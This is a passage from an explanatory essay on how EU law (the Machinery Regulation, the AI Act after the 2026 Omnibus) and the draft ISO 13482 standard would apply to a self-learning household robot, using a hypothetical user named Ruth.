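The most relevant European law is the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before selling it. According to the explanatory recitals, this assessment should cover the risks of software updates the manufacturer foresees and of any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by a farm machinery trade association, adds that the assessment of self-evolving machines must pay particular attention to where they move and what tasks they perform. The manufacturer of Ruth's robot would therefore have to decide before the sale which rooms and chores it may learn to handle.

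Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including vehicle lifts and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The machine-learning category covers only systems that ensure safety functions. A controller that caps the kettle's speed has a safety function, but a policy that learns to carry the kettle faster probably doesn't. If learning can't alter the controller, the maker may be able to certify the whole robot itself. This sensibly gives makers a reason to use fixed limits, but the part that learns to handle boiling water may not get an outside check.

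The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation contains no explicit technical definition and argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. The recitals exclude software that can't learn or evolve, but they don't settle whether the rule covers a network that learned before the sale and has stayed fixed since.

An update after the sale needs a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification". The European Parliament and Council define this as a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the maker planned for carrying speeds of up to 0.3 metres per second, the robot can carry Ruth's kettle faster, up to that limit, without a new assessment.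 An update that makes the robot worse at stopping for a hand increases the risk, but the remedy may be more training rather than a new guard. The update may then not count as a substantial modification, even though a monotonicity check is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for high-risk systems that keep learning after they are sold. Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will shape its later inputs. An example might be a robot that serves Ruth cereal until she starts asking for it, and then learns from her requests. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

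These rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws whose products are exempt from most of the Act. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must also reflect Article 15, but they don't have to reflect Article 43, so the Machinery Regulation's own definition still determines which updates need a new assessment.

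| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

A robot sold in the spring of 2027 would therefore come under the Machinery Regulation more than a year before the AI requirements have to apply. The Omnibus also lets member states allow real-world tests of such products if the maker and the authorities agree on a testing plan. These tests could include trials in ordinary homes.

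All of this assumes that a household robot legally counts as machinery. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. It doesn't make clear whether a two-armed robot with Wi-Fi is also an appliance. If it is, the regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour don't apply. The AI Act's high-risk rules might not apply either, because the Omnibus rules out that classification for products that need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference. But a robot sold by its maker to compensate for a disability could count as a medical device, and the AI Act's high-risk rules can still apply directly to medical devices. The same robot could therefore face stricter rules if its maker sold it for Ruth rather than for Sam.

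### ISO 13482

Manufacturers can show that they meet the law by following recognised technical standards, which are voluntary. The closest one for Ruth's robot is ISO 13482, whose current edition covers personal care robots and dates from 2014. According to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN, work on a second edition for service robots began in November 2021. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed that edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers robots in personal and commercial use and bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch. It isn't intended for medical applications, so it may not cover a robot that counts as a medical device.

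Nguyen and colleagues write that robot safety standards are generally meant for machines whose behaviour is fixed before use, and offer no clear way to recertify one that changes. A robot could meet the standard on the day Ruth bought it and have a different policy a month later. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the robot scalded her while carrying the kettle faster, since she asked it to speed up, the robot worked out the change and the maker designed the checks that let it through. The survey proposes first settling what a record of each change should contain and what standard to judge the change by. If the robot had saved every version of its policy, an investigator could at least load the version from the morning of the accident and have it carry the kettle again, filled with cold water.
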